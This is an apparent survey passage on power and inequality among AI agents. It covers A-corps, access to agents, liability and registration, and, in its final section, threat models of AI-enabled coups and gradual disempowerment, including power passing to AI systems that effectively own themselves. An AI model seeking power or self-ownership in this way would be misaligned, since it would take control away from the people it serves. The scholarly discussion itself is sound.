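Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, that would encourage AI agents to sort themselves by their goals. An A-corp could own property, make contracts and go to court. Humans would own it and AIs would run it, using a secure digital certificate to authorise every action. Since the A-corp would own the money and compute its AI managers needed, the managers would have a strong reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and eventually run out of money.

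If this worked, it would be natural to measure inequality by comparing the balances of A-corps, and their owners would be easy to trace. But the sorting could take a long time. Arbel and colleagues accept that managers would sometimes trust the wrong AIs, and a rich A-corp could survive many such mistakes. A-corps would also make ownership a poorer guide to control, since a person could own hundreds of them without knowing how their AI managers spent the money.

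### Access, quality and number

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) consider the power of the people who use agents rather than the wealth of the agents themselves. They argue that this power will depend on whether people have access to an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. An agent's quality includes its intelligence, speed, reliability and the tools it can use. Advantages in quality and number multiply. If one person has a single agent and another has 100 agents that each get twice as much done, the second person's agents do 200 times as much work.

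According to Sharp and colleagues, agents differ from earlier technologies in two ways. People can delegate whole goals to them, so how much a person can pursue no longer depends on their own time. Agents also compete with one another directly, for example when a company's agent negotiates with a customer's. In Project Deal, the stronger model got a price about $2.50 better per item. A company that made a million such deals would gain about $2.5 million, while each customer would lose too little to notice.

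The people and companies that run the services agents depend on can have power as well. They can decide which agents may use their cloud services, payment systems, databases and software, and on what terms. Sharp and colleagues suggest open standards so that no single company can shut an agent out.

Agents could also spread power. Running a capable agent is becoming cheaper, which could let a new company take on work that used to require a large staff. Consumers' agents could compare prices, negotiate and detect deceptive offers. Publicly provided agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who struggle with bureaucracy.

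Cheaper agents would not necessarily change anyone's share, though. If the price fell by 90 per cent and everyone spent as much as before, an owner with 900 agents would have 9,000, and someone with one agent would have ten. In the earlier example, the large owner would still have 90 per cent of the agents. Power would spread only if extra agents stopped being useful beyond some point. If ten agents are enough to check every price in a market, the owner of 9,000 can't check them any better than the owner of ten. But extra agents would remain useful in competing for a fixed number of jobs, or in flooding a public consultation with comments.

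Sharp and colleagues therefore consider "universal basic agency", a guarantee that everyone can use an agent of adequate quality, even if some people have more or better ones. In the earlier example, giving nine more agents to each of the 100 small owners would cut the large owner's share of agents from 90 to 47 per cent, as long as it did not buy more, which the guarantee would not prevent. They also warn that a government scheme with a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition.

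Their paper offers a research framework and does not measure how unequal access to agents already is. Some studies have found that AI tools help less experienced workers most, which would favour the more hopeful account. But Sharp and colleagues point out that those tools assisted workers, and that the benefit may disappear if agents take over the whole job.

### Registration, liability and records

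No one can tax owners, limit their votes or hold them responsible without knowing who they are. Hadfield and Koh compare the institutions this requires to the surnames, birth registers and company registers that people needed before they could trade safely with strangers. They describe two ways to make an agent accountable.

The first is to register each agent to a person or organisation that is responsible for everything it does. This would let a platform add up the balances of each owner's agents, but the law rarely holds people liable for actions they could not foresee or control. An owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may not know how it will try to do that.

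The second is to make the agent a legal person, like a company, with assets that a court can seize. But under a hard budget constraint, an agent with $100 can't pay $10,000 in damages, and an owner could regularly withdraw the profits and leave the agent nearly broke. Qu and colleagues also worry that owners could use legal personhood to shield themselves from liability. They suggest that courts should be able to freeze an agent's funds, that agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond, and that anyone who materially enables an agent's deployment or benefits from it should remain liable.

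Records of past behaviour help buyers avoid dishonest agents, but Hadfield and Koh note that permanent records can also lead buyers to choose the same few agents with long, favourable histories. Deleting old records could give other agents a chance, but also make it easier for bad agents to start again.

They also discuss licences for agents that work in fields such as law or finance. The rules could favour owners of many copies if one test covered every copy of an agent. A $900 test would then cost an owner of 900 copies $1 per agent, while the owner of a single agent would pay the full $900. Charging for each copy would remove this advantage but also make owners pay repeatedly to test the same program.

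### Power through control of AI labour

Several prominent accounts of AI and power don't depend on trading luck. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. A group with enough loyal AI workers would need the cooperation of fewer soldiers and officials. The danger comes from who controls the AI systems, and would be just as great if those systems had equal budgets or no money.

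Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process that needs no conspiracy. In the United States, they note, about 60 per cent of economic output pays for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so businesses depend on people both as workers and as customers. If AI replaced most human labour, wages would fall and people would have less influence over what the economy produces.

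A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages would depend less on its citizens, and so have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive to their citizens. Companies that profited from AI could also spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which would help them profit more.

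Equality among agents would not prevent any of this. A million agents could have identical balances while people's share of income fell towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues also consider it possible that power would pass to AI systems instead of to a few people, and that some of these systems might effectively own themselves.

They consider redistribution only a partial answer, because the state would gain power over people who lived on its payments. Refills that keep agents' budgets equal create a similar problem, since an operator that decides which accounts to refill has power over every owner that depends on the refills. Automatic rules that the operator can't change alone would reduce that power.

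Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that accounts of gradual decline treat technology as if it developed by its own logic and society merely adapted. Jedlička argues that they include the processes that reinforce the danger but omit those that would counteract it. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organise, and the resulting conflict could slow AI adoption, reverse it, or push countries in different directions. Jedlička draws on the historian Alex Roland, who argued that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

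Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, including whether people would notice the danger and coordinate, and whether governments, markets and culture could keep one another in check. They argue that companies and states that held back would lose out to competitors, and that the remedies could themselves weaken people's position. Their disagreement with Jedlička is therefore about how strong the opposing forces are, which neither paper measures. Jedlička's argument gives good reason to doubt a smooth, inevitable decline, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

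*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) similarly distinguishes resources from political power. It treats control of compute as at most an enabling condition for a seizure of power, which also requires people with a political project. Likewise, an owner with 90 per cent of the money in an agent economy may control that market and nothing else if the money is worth little outside the platform and other owners can leave. The owner's wealth becomes a wider concern if the others can't do without the market, or if the owner can exchange its balance for compute, companies or political influence elsewhere.
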